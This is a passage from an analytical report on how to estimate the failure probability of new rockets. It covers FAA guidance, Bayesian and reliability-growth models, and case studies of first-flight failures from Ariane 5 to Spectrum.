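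The switch after the second flight lowers a new entrant's estimated chance of failure even if both of its first two flights fail. The estimate starts at 0.86 and drops to 0.72 for the third flight, because the table then ignores the record of other new entrants. With a Bayesian update, two failures would instead raise the estimate, from 9/13 (69%) to 11/15 (73%).

The FAA and the US Air Force had outside experts review a draft of the guide. The reviewers judged the methods valid given how little data there was, and counted "justifiable conservative tendencies" among the methods' strengths. One team found that some methods departed from strict classical statistics, but that full rigour was impractical with so little data.

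### The 2025 draft circular

The current licensing rules, Part 450, took effect in March 2021 and have governed all FAA launch licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, operators may choose how to estimate the chance of failure from similar vehicles' records. The FAA's draft circular of August 2025 describes one acceptable method.

The operator chooses criteria for similarity and divides the flight into phases, then scores the past flights, checks that the criteria make a real difference, and chooses the final set of flights and their weights. The FAA prefers separate estimates for each stage or phase to a single estimate for the whole vehicle. A phase that never starts because of an earlier failure gets no score, so a rocket that explodes during its first-stage burn counts as a first-stage failure and provides no evidence about its second stage. Operators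 can use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as an input if the overall analysis agrees with the flight record. This condition is sensible because early flights often fail through design errors, poor quality control and faulty installation, which Cross and Vesely (2018) list among the causes of failure that component-based calculations miss.

The draft suggests checking the criteria by calculating a beta distribution with a Jeffreys prior for each group and seeing how much the distributions overlap. Its example uses the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, of which 19 out of 67 failed. The FAA splits these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

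| Group in the FAA's example | Failures | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Medium | 4 | 27 | 15% |
| Low | 5 | 26 | 19% |

The high-risk group hardly overlaps with the others, so the FAA considers it distinct. The "low" and "medium" groups overlap heavily, and the medium group failed slightly less often than the low one. The overall rate of 28% is far below the 73% for new entrants in the 2005 guide, partly because "new operators" here include some that had already built a rocket. The example also covers second flights.

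This check can mislead, because an analyst who tries enough ways of dividing 67 flights will eventually find a group that looks distinct by chance. The FAA therefore asks for criteria with a logical basis, and notes that there would be no reason to separate every fourth flight from the rest. The high-risk group here is credible because its 71% failure rate is close to the rate for new entrants in other counts.

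The draft also removes the abrupt switch after two flights. Under the draft, operators should normally keep similar vehicles in the calculation and update the estimate with their own flights. An operator may drop the other vehicles only after its own rocket has a long record that clearly differs from theirs. The draft no longer treats the old binomial table as a preferred method, because the table ignores prior information.

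After a failure, the operator can check the method by counting the flights since the previous failure. If that number is below 1 / (1.5 × P), where P is the predicted failure probability, the method needs review. For a predicted probability of 5%, the threshold is about 13 flights. In the FAA's example, first-stage failures on flights 3 and 40 are 37 flights apart, so the method passes the check.

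The FAA does not appear to have finalized the circular. Comments on the draft closed on 24 September 2025, according to its notice, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). The agency's list of issued circulars, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, did not include the circular in April 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

On 9 November 2026, the FAA published three other proposed changes to Part 450. They concern flight aborts and protection against accidents with multiple casualties, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). None of them, as described there, changes the rule on failure probability. Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

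### Safety estimates and forecasts

The FAA uses failure probabilities to calculate risk to the public, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its consequences. Suppose a failure on some route would injure 0.0002 people on average. A failure probability of 0.69 gives 0.00014 expected casualties per launch, and 0.86 gives 0.00017. If the estimate is too high, the company may have to change its route or take other unnecessary precautions. If it is too low, people under the flight path face more danger than the regulator meant to allow. Underestimating the risk is worse, so a regulator has good reason to err on the high side.

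If each percentage point of underestimation is four times as bad as each point of overestimation, the best estimate is the value that the true failure probability has a 20% chance of exceeding. The 2005 guide's upper limit is roughly that value, although the FAA does not justify it with such a ratio. A forecaster has no reason to treat the two errors differently and should use the mean.

The 2025 draft illustrates the difference with a two-stage rocket that is equally likely to fail in either stage, give or take 10 percentage points. At Vandenberg in California, the public is more exposed during the first-stage burn, so a cautious analysis would put 60% of the failure probability there. At Cape Canaveral, the second stage exposes more people, so the same analysis would put 60% in that stage. Both assumptions can't be true of the same rocket, but each is reasonable for protecting the people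 near its launch site.

The 51 first flights since 2010 can test the methods because the 1980 to 2002 counts don't include them. For each method, multiplying the estimated chance of failure in each group by the number of flights in that group (18 and 33) gives the predicted number of failures.

| Method | New entrant | Experienced developer | Predicted failures in 51 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, 1980 to 2002 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 22 |
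| Same record with a uniform prior | 0.69 | 0.30 | 22 |
| FAA proposal, 2000 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 16 |
| FAA guide, 2005 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 29 |
| Australian formula | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13 |

The actual number of failures was 22, exactly as predicted. This is partly luck, since chance alone would typically move the total by about three in either direction. The definition of experience also differs slightly between the two periods. Adding the seven Chinese rockets missing from the list gives 24 failures in 58 flights, compared with 26 predicted using the uniform prior, so the result doesn't depend on leaving them out.

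The 2005 guide overestimated the number of failures by seven, as expected from a deliberately high estimate. The 2000 proposal was too low overall, and the error came entirely from new entrants. It would have predicted between five and six failures in their 18 flights, but 13 failed. A fixed failure rate that looked cautious for rockets in general would have badly understated the risk for new entrants, the riskiest group.

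### Differences between rockets in the same group

These calculations assume that every rocket in a group has the same failure probability, but individual rockets differ widely. By the end of 2019, Atlas V had succeeded on 80 of 81 launches and Iran's Safir on 4 of 9, according to Yoo and Kim. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each rocket its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution for its group. The analyst estimates the group's distribution and the individual probabilities together, so the estimate for a rocket with few flights also uses the other rockets' records.

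In *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems*, Johnson, Moosman and Cotter (2005) applied this approach to new launch vehicles. Their model uses a quality index to treat experienced and inexperienced manufacturers separately for the first few flights. It then pools their results, assuming that the inexperienced manufacturers have gained experience by then. With suitable priors, the model can reproduce reliability growth, in which failures become less likely as engineers find and correct defects. Johnson and his colleagues present the rocket estimates only to illustrate the method, and state that neither the Air Force nor the FAA endorsed them.

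How much rockets vary in reliability doesn't affect the estimate for a first flight, but it determines how far the result should shift the estimate for that rocket. Suppose that new entrants' rockets fail 70% of the time on average. If their failure probabilities vary widely, as in a beta distribution with a = 1.4 and b = 0.6, one success lowers a rocket's estimated failure probability from 70% to 47%. If the probabilities are similar, with a = 14 and b = 6, the same success lowers it only to 67%.

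We cannot tell from first-flight counts which of these is closer to the truth, because each rocket has only one first flight. The counts would look the same whether every rocket had a 70% chance of failing or 70% of rockets were certain to fail and the rest certain to succeed. We can distinguish the two only with data from later flights of the same rockets.

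## What the later flights of the same rocket show

Rockets become more reliable as flights expose defects that ground tests missed and engineers correct them. How much a failed first flight matters for a rocket's fifth or fiftieth depends on how quickly this happens. Later flights also provide some evidence of how much new rockets differ in risk.

### The power-law model

The usual model of reliability growth goes back to J. T. Duane, who studied failures of aircraft equipment in the 1960s. He plotted the average time between failures against total operating time, both on logarithmic scales, and got a straight line. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, applied the same idea to rockets by counting flights instead of hours. In their version, the probability of failure on flight T is αT⁻ᵝ, where α is the probability of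 failure on the first flight and β measures how fast the rocket improves. A β of zero means the rocket never improves, and a negative β, for which the formula is slightly different, means it gets worse.

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.45. Each doubling of the flight number then cuts the failure probability by 27%. The probability falls from 50% on the first flight to 37% on the second, 18% on the tenth and 6% on the hundredth.

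The power-law curve keeps falling forever, but real failure rates usually level off. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes the typical pattern as a steep early decline followed by a longer period at a constant rate. The power law is therefore safer for describing a rocket's first few dozen flights than for predicting its two-hundredth.

### Falcon 9's first nineteen flights

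Everett and Dezfuli, who worked for the contractor ISL and for NASA, examined whether Falcon 9 was likely to become safe enough to carry astronauts. Their paper is not an official NASA position. NASA wanted the chance of losing a crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000. If the escape system saves the crew in 85% of launch failures, meeting that limit requires a rocket that fails on at most 0.7% of flights.

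By Everett and Dezfuli's count, Falcon 9 flew 18 successful missions before failing on its 19th in June 2015. Under the model, the probability of this sequence is (1 − α) × (1 − α2⁻ᵝ) × … × (1 − α18⁻ᵝ) × α19⁻ᵝ. They combined this with a uniform prior for α and chose a range from −0.5 to 1 for β, with 0.45 as the most plausible value. They based the choice for β on an engineering handbook, which gives 0.3 to 0.6 for nearly all improvement programmes, and on the records of the Space Shuttle (0.41), Atlas V and Delta IV (both 0.50).

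The estimated chance of failure was 6.2% on the 20th flight, falling to about 5% by the 40th. Even if Falcon 9 never failed again, the estimate would not drop to 0.7% until flight 129.

The predicted improvement came from the prior, not from Falcon 9's own flights. Because the only failure came last, the best fit to the flight record alone gave β = −0.035, which describes a rocket getting slowly worse. Everett and Dezfuli attributed the timing to chance, since other rockets generally improve and one late failure is weak evidence against that. This is reasonable, but it means their study is not evidence that Falcon 9 was improving. They also counted the October 2012 flight, which lost an engine and a small satellite, as a success. Slingshot Aerospace counts it as a failure, and an early failure would have made the record look less like a decline.

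The accident shows how long a defect can stay hidden. Investigators believed that a steel strut inside the second stage's oxygen tank broke at about a fifth of its certified load, releasing a bottle of high-pressure helium. SpaceX had used the same type of strut on every earlier flight. After the accident, it tested thousands of them, found several more that failed well below their rating, and stopped using them.

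Falcon 9 did much better than the average forecast. One exploded on the pad in September 2016 while SpaceX was preparing a test firing, but Falcon 9 then flew more than 300 missions before losing one in flight, in July 2024. A rocket with a 0.7% chance of failure per flight would have only about a 12% chance of 300 successes in a row, so Falcon 9 probably did better than the required level on average. Everett and Dezfuli had given it a 6% chance of being that reliable by flight 40. SpaceX also redesigned the rocket several times, so the flights were not all of the same vehicle.

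### Second to sixth flights

One rocket's history may be unusual, but Slingshot Aerospace's table covers 39 rockets introduced since 2010. Just under half of them failed on their first flight. The table also gives the results of flights two to five, and twelve of the rockets had completed all five flights.

| Flight | Failures, all rockets in the table | Failures, the twelve rockets with five flights |
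|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 39 | 4 of 12 |
| Second | 7 of 26 (27%) | 1 of 12 |
| Third | 1 of 18 (6%) | 0 of 12 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The numbers are small and a few entries are doubtful. Japan's tiny SS-520 is listed with two failures, although its second attempt put a satellite into orbit in February 2018. The only third flight counted as a failure is that of South Korea's KSLV-II, which delivered its main satellite but did not release one of the small ones. Long March 5's third flight, a success in 2019, is missing.

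None of the twelve rockets failed on its fifth flight, but that is partly luck. No failures in 12 flights would be reasonably consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 24%, and three of the twelve (Japan's Epsilon, Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne and Firefly's Alpha) failed on their sixth flight. Across flights two to six, the twelve rockets failed 6 times in 60, or 10%. That is far below their first-flight rate of 33% but still nearly twice the average for all launches.

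Older rockets show a fairly similar pattern. For vehicles introduced between 1980 and early 2002, The Space Review found that the failure rate stayed at least twice the 6% average through the first eight flights, and was three or four times the average for much of that time. Experienced companies did slightly worse on their second flights (38% failures) than on their first (33%). New companies' failure rate fell from 73% on their first flights to 57% on their second and 33% on their third. The article concludes that a new company is almost certain to have a failure in its first two launches, though its figures imply a chance of about 88% if the two results are independent.

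Second flights also give some evidence on how much rockets differ in reliability. In Slingshot Aerospace's table, 13 rockets flew again after failing the first time, and five of them failed again. Another 13 flew again after succeeding, and two of those failed. The first group may have contained worse rockets, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly two times in five if the two groups were equally reliable. The results don't fit the extreme possibility that most new rockets are bound to fail and the rest are sound, unless repairs fixed many of the first kind. The effects of repairs are hard to separate from differences between rockets, because engineers always change something after a failure.

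### Rockets that drop out of the record

The failure rate can fall from one flight to the next even if engineers learn nothing. Suppose that 50 new rockets each have an 80% chance of failing on every flight and another 50 each have a 20% chance. Developers never improve their rockets, and they give up after one failure. Half of the 100 rockets fail on the first flight. Of the 50 that fly again, 40 are from the better group, so only 32% fail on the second flight. On the third flight, 24% fail, which is less than half the first-flight rate.

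The older record shows this survivorship effect. The Space Review attributes much of the new companies' apparent improvement by the third launch to the fact that many did not survive their second, and its percentages support this. Only 11 rockets from new companies made a first flight in that period, so the 57% failure rate on second flights must be 4 failures in 7 flights. Four of the 11 rockets had therefore not made a second flight, and the 33% failure rate on third flights is based on six flights at most.

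Since 2010, the 26 rockets that flew at least twice failed on 13 of their first flights and 7 of their second. Dropouts cannot explain this fall from 50% to 27%, because both figures cover the same rockets. The fall reflects either learning or chance, and a change this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in nine.

Survivorship probably matters more from the third flight on. With a first-flight failure rate of 46% and a β of 0.45, the power law predicts about 11 failures in the 43 third, fourth and fifth flights in the table, but there were only three. This may be partly because first flights expose the crudest errors, which are also the easiest to fix. But rockets that did badly on their second flights were also less likely to make a third. Even the column for the twelve rockets with five flights has this bias, because a rocket that keeps failing is less likely to reach a fifth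 flight. A typical new rocket therefore improves more slowly than either column suggests.

### Falcon 1's four flights

SpaceX's Falcon 1 could easily have been abandoned. Its first three flights failed, each for a different reason, before it reached orbit.

The first flight, in March 2006, lasted about half a minute. SpaceX at first suspected that a technician had left a pipe fitting loose. A government review board found instead that a small aluminium nut had cracked from corrosion beneath its surface, SpaceNews reported. Fuel leaked onto the engine and caught fire, causing a loss of gas pressure that closed the propellant valves. SpaceX switched to stainless-steel nuts, which were cheaper, and added more checks before launch.

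Because that flight ended so early, the second stage was first tested in flight on the next launch, in March 2007. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX lays out its to-do list before next Falcon 1 launch* describes how the first stage bumped the second stage's engine nozzle as it fell away. The second stage swung hard to correct its course, which set the liquid oxygen sloshing in its tank. The stage rolled faster and faster until the propellant moved away from the pipes feeding the engine, and the engine stopped about 90 seconds early. SpaceX engineers used the flight data to identify eight faults, only one of which had prevented the rocket from reaching orbit. They added baffles to the tank to stop the sloshing.

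SpaceX then fitted a new version of the first-stage engine, which used fuel to cool its walls. On the third flight, in August 2008, fuel left in the cooling system produced a little thrust after shutdown, and the first stage ran into the second. Elon Musk explained in a statement quoted by Universe Today that the effect had barely registered in ground tests because the pressure in the engine chamber was only about 10 pounds per square inch, less than that of the surrounding air. In a vacuum, the thrust was enough to cause the collision. SpaceX fixed the problem by waiting slightly longer before separating the stages.

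The fourth rocket flew eight weeks later and reached orbit. Falcon 1 made one more flight, also successful, before SpaceX retired it. A forecaster who relied only on the record of new entrants and Falcon 1's three failures would have put the chance that the fourth flight would fail at about 75%. SpaceX's engineers had reason to be more hopeful, because they knew what had gone wrong and the last repair was simple.

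Learning this way also takes money. Musk had put about $100 million into the rocket. After the third loss, he said that SpaceX aimed to always have enough cash for another three launches, according to The Space Review's *Looking (far) ahead*. A company that could afford just two or three attempts would have had only failures.

Some of these lessons were already half a century old. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* recounts that propellant sloshing destroyed an early Jupiter missile in the 1950s, and that leftover thrust made an Atlas overtake its warhead and a Thor run into its payload in the 1960s. The article also compares the failed aluminium fitting with aluminium tubing that melted on an early Atlas, but that parallel is weaker because the fitting failed from corrosion. It attributes the repetition to the industry's habit of keeping such knowledge in engineers' heads.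 If that is right, experienced developers have an advantage partly because they employ people who remember earlier failures, while a new company has to learn some of the same lessons in flight.

### Design changes and the Centaur upper stage

Falcon 1's third loss came from an improved engine. The new engine behaved differently from the old one at shutdown, which introduced a fault the first two rockets did not have.

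The same thing happened repeatedly over the much longer history of the Centaur, an American upper stage that has flown on several rockets since the 1960s. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, by Morse, Putney and Fragola, shows that the stage's average failure rate over its whole history understates the risk of the first launches by a factor of almost 10 and overstates that of the last ones by a factor of more than 3. The early risk was therefore roughly 30 times the late risk.

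The decline was uneven, and a number of the failures followed changes engineers made to improve the stage or adapt it to new rockets. Morse and colleagues found that the overall curve was an average of separate growth curves, one for each configuration. A forecaster who treats a modified rocket's first flight as just another flight of the old rocket will miss the extra risk at the start of a new curve. Treating the modified rocket as entirely new would overestimate the risk, because most of its parts have already flown.

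New conditions can expose a fault even without a redesign. On an Atlas V launch in June 2007, an unusually long burn of the Centaur upper stage's engine caused a valve to leak hydrogen into space. The stage ran out of fuel before reaching its intended speed. The Space Review notes that earlier tests of the valve had used nitrogen, which was safer to handle but not similar enough to hydrogen to reveal the problem.

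### Vulcan and New Glenn in 2026

Vulcan and New Glenn, two large American rockets that reached orbit on their first flights, ran into serious trouble in 2026. United Launch Alliance (ULA), one of the most experienced launch companies in the world, makes Vulcan, and Blue Origin, a new entrant, makes New Glenn.

| Rocket | Launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | 1. January 2024 | Success |
| Vulcan | 2. October 2024 | Payload delivered, but a solid booster's nozzle malfunctioned |
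| Vulcan | 3. August 2025 | Success |
| Vulcan | 4. February 2026 | Payload delivered, but a solid booster's nozzle malfunctioned |
| Vulcan | 5. November 2026 | Failure, with 40 satellites lost |
| New Glenn | 1. January 2025 | Payload delivered, booster lost |
| New Glenn | 2. November 2025 | Success, booster recovered |
| New Glenn | 3. April 2026 | Failure, with the satellite left too low; booster recovered |

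All four of Vulcan's missions before November succeeded, but *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) points out that only the first and third flights went as planned. On the other two, the main stage made up for a weakened booster. These problems led the US Space Force to move several launches to SpaceX, and Vulcan did not fly for nine months after the second nozzle problem.

The repair seems to have worked. On 15 November all six solid boosters performed normally with their improved nozzles, according to ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026). The rocket was lost because its main stage produced too little thrust from shortly after liftoff. The second stage's engines worked, but it separated at too low an altitude and speed to reach orbit. Three days later, ULA said that too little fuel had reached the main engines and that the engines were not at fault, according to Xinhua's *Preliminary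 review points to inadequate fuel supply in Vulcan rocket launch anomaly* (2026). The root cause was still under investigation.

Four missions without a loss were weak evidence that the rocket was mature. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, they imply a 1 in 6 chance of failure on the fifth. The fifth launch also used a new version of the upper stage, but early findings suggest the fault was in the main stage, so the change may be unrelated to the loss.

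New Glenn's problems also had different causes. Blue Origin lost the booster on the first flight because its engines did not restart for the re-entry burn, according to Ex Terra JSC's *FAA Closes New Glenn Mishap Investigation*. The next booster landed, flew again on the third mission and landed again. The upper stage failed on that mission because a leak of very cold fluid froze a hydraulic line and an engine lost thrust. Blue Origin identified nine corrective actions, and the FAA cleared the rocket to fly again on 22 May.

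Six days later, the fourth New Glenn exploded on its pad during a test firing of its main engines. Blue Origin traced the explosion to an oxygen valve on one of the seven engines, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). Vulcan uses a version of the same engine, so Blue Origin planned to modify the valves for both rockets. (The article has the satellites on board at the time. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn Rocket Explodes on Launchpad* (2026) said that none were, and since the satellites were Amazon's, that account is more reliable.)

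The explosion wrecked Blue Origin's only orbital launch site. By late October the company had rebuilt the tower and hoped to fly again in November, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026). New Glenn had still not flown by 5 December. The explosion does not count as a flight, so New Glenn's official record remains one failure in three.

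## Investigations of failed first flights

Investigations of lost rockets often show whether engineers could have found the fault before launch. Ariane 5, the Soviet N-1, Electron, H3 and Spectrum all failed on their first flights, each for a different reason. Feasible ground tests would probably have exposed the faults that caused the Ariane 5, N-1 and Electron failures.

### Ariane 5's guidance software

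On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 swerved off course about 30 seconds after liftoff, broke up and exploded. ESA and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a number too large for the guidance software to store.

The rocket had two identical guidance units, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. One was active and the other was a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the units on the pad, which had no use after liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed launch teams to restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did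 not need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value always stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the conversion failed. The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error, and it did. The standby unit had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason.

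The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which processed it as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. That set off the self-destruct system, as designed.

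A spare unit protects against random breakdowns, but not against a design error that both units share. If each unit had an independent 1% chance of breaking during a flight, both would break on only 1 flight in 10,000. But Ariane 5's two units shared a design error that made both certain to fail on its trajectory. The board criticised the programme for planning only for random hardware failures and assuming that software was correct until someone found a fault.

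Engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause one and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data, and the programme's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The reasoning was also hard for outside reviewers to find among so many documents.

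Engineers would have caught the fault on the ground if they had put a guidance unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerations from the planned trajectory. The programme had intended to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead. One reason was that the units should already have passed their own tests. Another was that the simulation facility could not produce test signals as precise as those of the real sensors. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it better to give up some precision than to leave out such critical equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

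The board made 14 recommendations, and most of the corrections were due before the next flight. It recommended that the alignment routine stop at liftoff and that guidance units keep sending their best available data after an error. It also called for complete flight simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and for outside reviewers who would examine the engineers' arguments instead of only confirming that checks had taken place.

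### The N-1's first stage

The Soviet Union built the N-1 rocket to send cosmonauts to the Moon. Its first stage had 30 engines, and engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground. They had not fired the installed engines individually either, because some of the valves could work only once. Instead, they fired two engines from each batch of six and, if both passed, installed the other four.

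On the N-1's first flight, on 21 February 1969, the engine control system wrongly shut down one engine soon after ignition, then shut down the opposite one to keep the thrust balanced. The rocket could fly without them, but vibration in another engine broke small gas and propellant lines, and leaking propellant started a fire in the tail. The fire damaged the control system's cables. About 70 seconds into the flight, the system shut down all the remaining engines, and the rocket crashed some 50 kilometres from the pad.

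Firing the whole stage on the ground would probably have revealed at least some of this, since it would have exposed the control system and pipework to the noise, heat and vibration of 30 engines. Leonid Voskresensky, who ran testing under the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had argued for building a test stand for this, but Korolev refused because of the cost and delay. Of these cases, the N-1 is the clearest example of a senior engineer warning about the missing test.

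After the loss, engineers modified the control system and improved the fire protection, but they still did not build the stand. In July 1969, the second N-1 fell back onto its pad and destroyed it. The third and fourth failed in 1971 and 1972, also while the first stage was firing. Engineers later developed a version of the engine that they could test and then fly, but the programme ended before any N-1 flew with it.

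### Electron's tracking equipment

Rocket Lab's Electron was flying normally when safety officials ended its first flight on 25 May 2017. Four minutes after liftoff from New Zealand, when the rocket was at an altitude of 224 kilometres, they stopped receiving reliable data on its position. Standard procedure required them to terminate the flight, because a rocket that nobody can track might be heading towards people.

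Rocket Lab traced the loss of data to ground equipment run by a contractor. The equipment translated the rocket's radio signals into position data for the safety officials, but the contractor had not switched on the error correction. Rocket Lab's own receivers did not lose the data. When engineers replayed the recorded signals through correctly configured equipment, the position data came out intact.

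An end-to-end rehearsal with a realistically weak or noisy signal could have caught this mistake, and the fix was a change of setting and procedure. Rocket Lab mentions no earlier warning in its account. The flight ended too soon to prove that the rocket would have reached orbit, but the next Electron reached orbit in January 2018 with no major hardware changes.

First-flight counts rightly include this loss, because anyone estimating whether a satellite will reach orbit needs to allow for mistakes on the ground as well as in the rocket. But the loss is not evidence that Electron itself was badly designed.

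### H3's second stage

The first stage of Japan's H3 worked on 7 March 2023, but the second-stage engine never started. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) sent a destruct command about 14 minutes after liftoff and lost the Earth observation satellite on board.

Flight data showed that the second stage had received the command to ignite. Its controller then detected an electrical fault and cut power to the engine, first on the main channel and then on the backup. JAXA could not recover the stage or identify a single cause from the data. After months of tests, it narrowed the possibilities to three. The unit that produces the engine's ignition spark might have short-circuited, or it might have drawn too much current because of a damaged part. The third possibility was a fault in the controller's main channel that spread to the backup.

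Whether a ground test could have caught the fault depends on which explanation is right. A closer check of the voltages in the spark unit might have found an overstressed part, but a weak spot that short-circuited only after several minutes of vibration during the climb could have passed every normal test. No earlier warning about these parts is known.

JAXA took precautions against all three possible causes. It improved the insulation and inspection of the spark unit and changed the controller so that a fault could not spread between channels in the same way. This was sensible because the diagnosis was uncertain. The second H3 reached orbit in February 2024, but its success does not show which precaution mattered.

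### Spectrum's loss of control

Spectrum, built by the German company Isar Aerospace, began swinging off course about 20 seconds after it left its pad in Norway on 30 March 2025. The flight termination system activated within 30 seconds of liftoff, and the rocket fell into the sea close to the pad. According to European Spaceflight's *Spectrum Rocket Stages Arrive at Launch Facility for Second Flight*, Isar identified two causes: a vent valve opened when it should not have, and the rocket lost control of its orientation as it began a planned roll.

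Alexandre Dalloneau, who was in charge of launch operations at Isar, explained the loss of control more specifically, saying that the company had not properly characterised how the rocket would bend at liftoff (Zimmerman, *Isar outlines what caused the failure on the first launch*). Long, thin rockets flex, and their motion sensors pick up the flexing as well as any real change of direction. If the control system responds wrongly to the flexing, its corrections can make the motion worse. The valve's role is less clear. Venting gas can push a rocket sideways or change the pressure in a tank, but the bending alone might have been enough to cause the loss of control.

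Ground tests could have caught part of this problem. Engineers can shake a complete rocket to measure how it bends, but they still have to calculate how it will behave under thrust when it is released from the pad. Dalloneau said the conditions at liftoff were outside what Isar had expected, which suggests nobody at the company had recognised the problem.

Isar finished its investigation within two months and reviewed the findings with Norway's civil aviation authority, according to Move the Needle's *How Isar Aerospace reached orbit in seven unforgiving minutes* (2026). The company revised its models of the rocket's bending and made other corrections. On 5 September 2026 the second Spectrum reached orbit and released five small satellites, as DLR's *First orbital flight of the SPECTRUM commercial launch vehicle from Germany* (2026) reports.

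### Common types of cause

Ground tests could have fully reproduced Ariane 5's software error and the wrong setting in Electron's tracking equipment. Developers often say that a first flight reveals problems that ground tests cannot, but this is only sometimes true, as it was of the leftover thrust that destroyed the third Falcon 1.

It is harder to tell whether ground testing could have exposed the faults behind the loss of Australia's Eris in July 2025. According to Gilmour Space's *Update on Eris TestFlight1 Investigation* (2026), one of the four first-stage motors lost thrust about nine seconds after ignition, and a second did so at about 17 seconds. The company found two independent faults in the system that pumped oxidiser into the motors, with electrical and thermal problems in the electric pump motors and their power electronics. It described the flight as a way to uncover conditions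 "not fully replicable in ground testing". Pumps can run on a test stand for much longer than 17 seconds, so a ground test might have exposed these faults. But the heat and vibration of four motors in flight may have been worse than anything on the stand, and the company does not specify in its update which conditions caused the faults.

Parts that work separately can also fail in combination. Ariane 5's guidance unit followed its specification when it shut down, and the main computer steered correctly for the data it received. But the guidance unit's specification did not account for how the main computer would interpret its error messages. On the N-1, tests of single engines could not show how 30 engines together would affect the control system and the surrounding pipes. Such faults are a strong reason to test complete systems, even when every part has passed its own tests.

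Reused hardware and software are usually safer than new designs because earlier flights have exposed many of their faults, but that record applies only to the conditions in which they flew. The guidance software had worked on Ariane 4 because that rocket could not gain horizontal velocity fast enough to cause the overflow, so its years of success did not show that it would work on a faster trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that every critical device come with a statement of its limits, which engineers could compare with each new use.

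Most of these losses involved organisational errors. The Ariane partners agreed to leave out the trajectory data, Korolev overruled the engineer in charge of testing, and Rocket Lab relied on a contractor's equipment that nobody had properly checked. But "organisation" is such a broad category that it explains little unless an investigator can identify a specific decision and a realistic alternative. The N-1 programme had a realistic alternative, since it did build test stands for the upper stages.

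These types of cause overlap, so counting failures by type would be a mistake. The Ariane 5 failure alone involved reused software, an interaction between two computers and several poor decisions about testing.

### NASA's study of human root causes

In *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2019) tried to measure how often human errors contribute to failures and to use the result for forecasting. Ross and Nieberding, former NASA executives with more than 30 years each in the field, had reviewed 54 failures and other serious incidents. Launch vehicles accounted for 26, spacecraft for 16, and other systems, such as aircraft and test facilities, for the rest. They used accident reports and interviews to find the direct cause of each incident. They then judged its root causes, usually more than one, and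 sorted these into 12 categories.

Human errors made up 87% of the root causes, and hardware failures less than 9%. Inadequate testing, poor systems engineering (the work of making the parts function as a whole), engineering errors and process errors together accounted for 63%. The random failure of a part was the sole root cause in only one case.

The failure of a Titan IV mission in 1999 shows how the classification works. The rocket's Centaur upper stage tumbled and left a military satellite in a useless orbit. The direct cause was that someone had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one. The root causes were that software checks missed the mistake, tests used default values instead of the real ones, and launch-site staff noticed something unusual but did not follow it up properly.

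The 87% figure is a share of root causes, not of failures, and it depends heavily on definitions. NASA's rules define a root cause as an organisational factor, and Ross and Nieberding counted the absence of an action that would have prevented the failure as a root cause. By these definitions, almost any defect that reaches flight can count as human error, because a better test or inspection would have found it. The corroded nut that caused the first Falcon 1 to fail could count as a hardware failure or as a poor choice of material. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose accident model Williams and colleagues considered, objects to separating direct causes from root causes.

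The finding that parts rarely fail purely at random is probably sounder, although it relies on the same judgements. It also fits the five first flights, none of which clearly failed because a well-designed and properly tested part happened to break, though H3's may have.

An assessor turns these findings into a forecast by scoring a new rocket from 0 to 1 in each of the 12 categories, with higher scores for more serious problems, and adding the scores. Williams and colleagues compared this total with the totals for 21 past failures, which came from series of launches and test flights with 359 flights in all. The estimated probability of failure is the number of past failures with the same total or a lower one, divided by 359.

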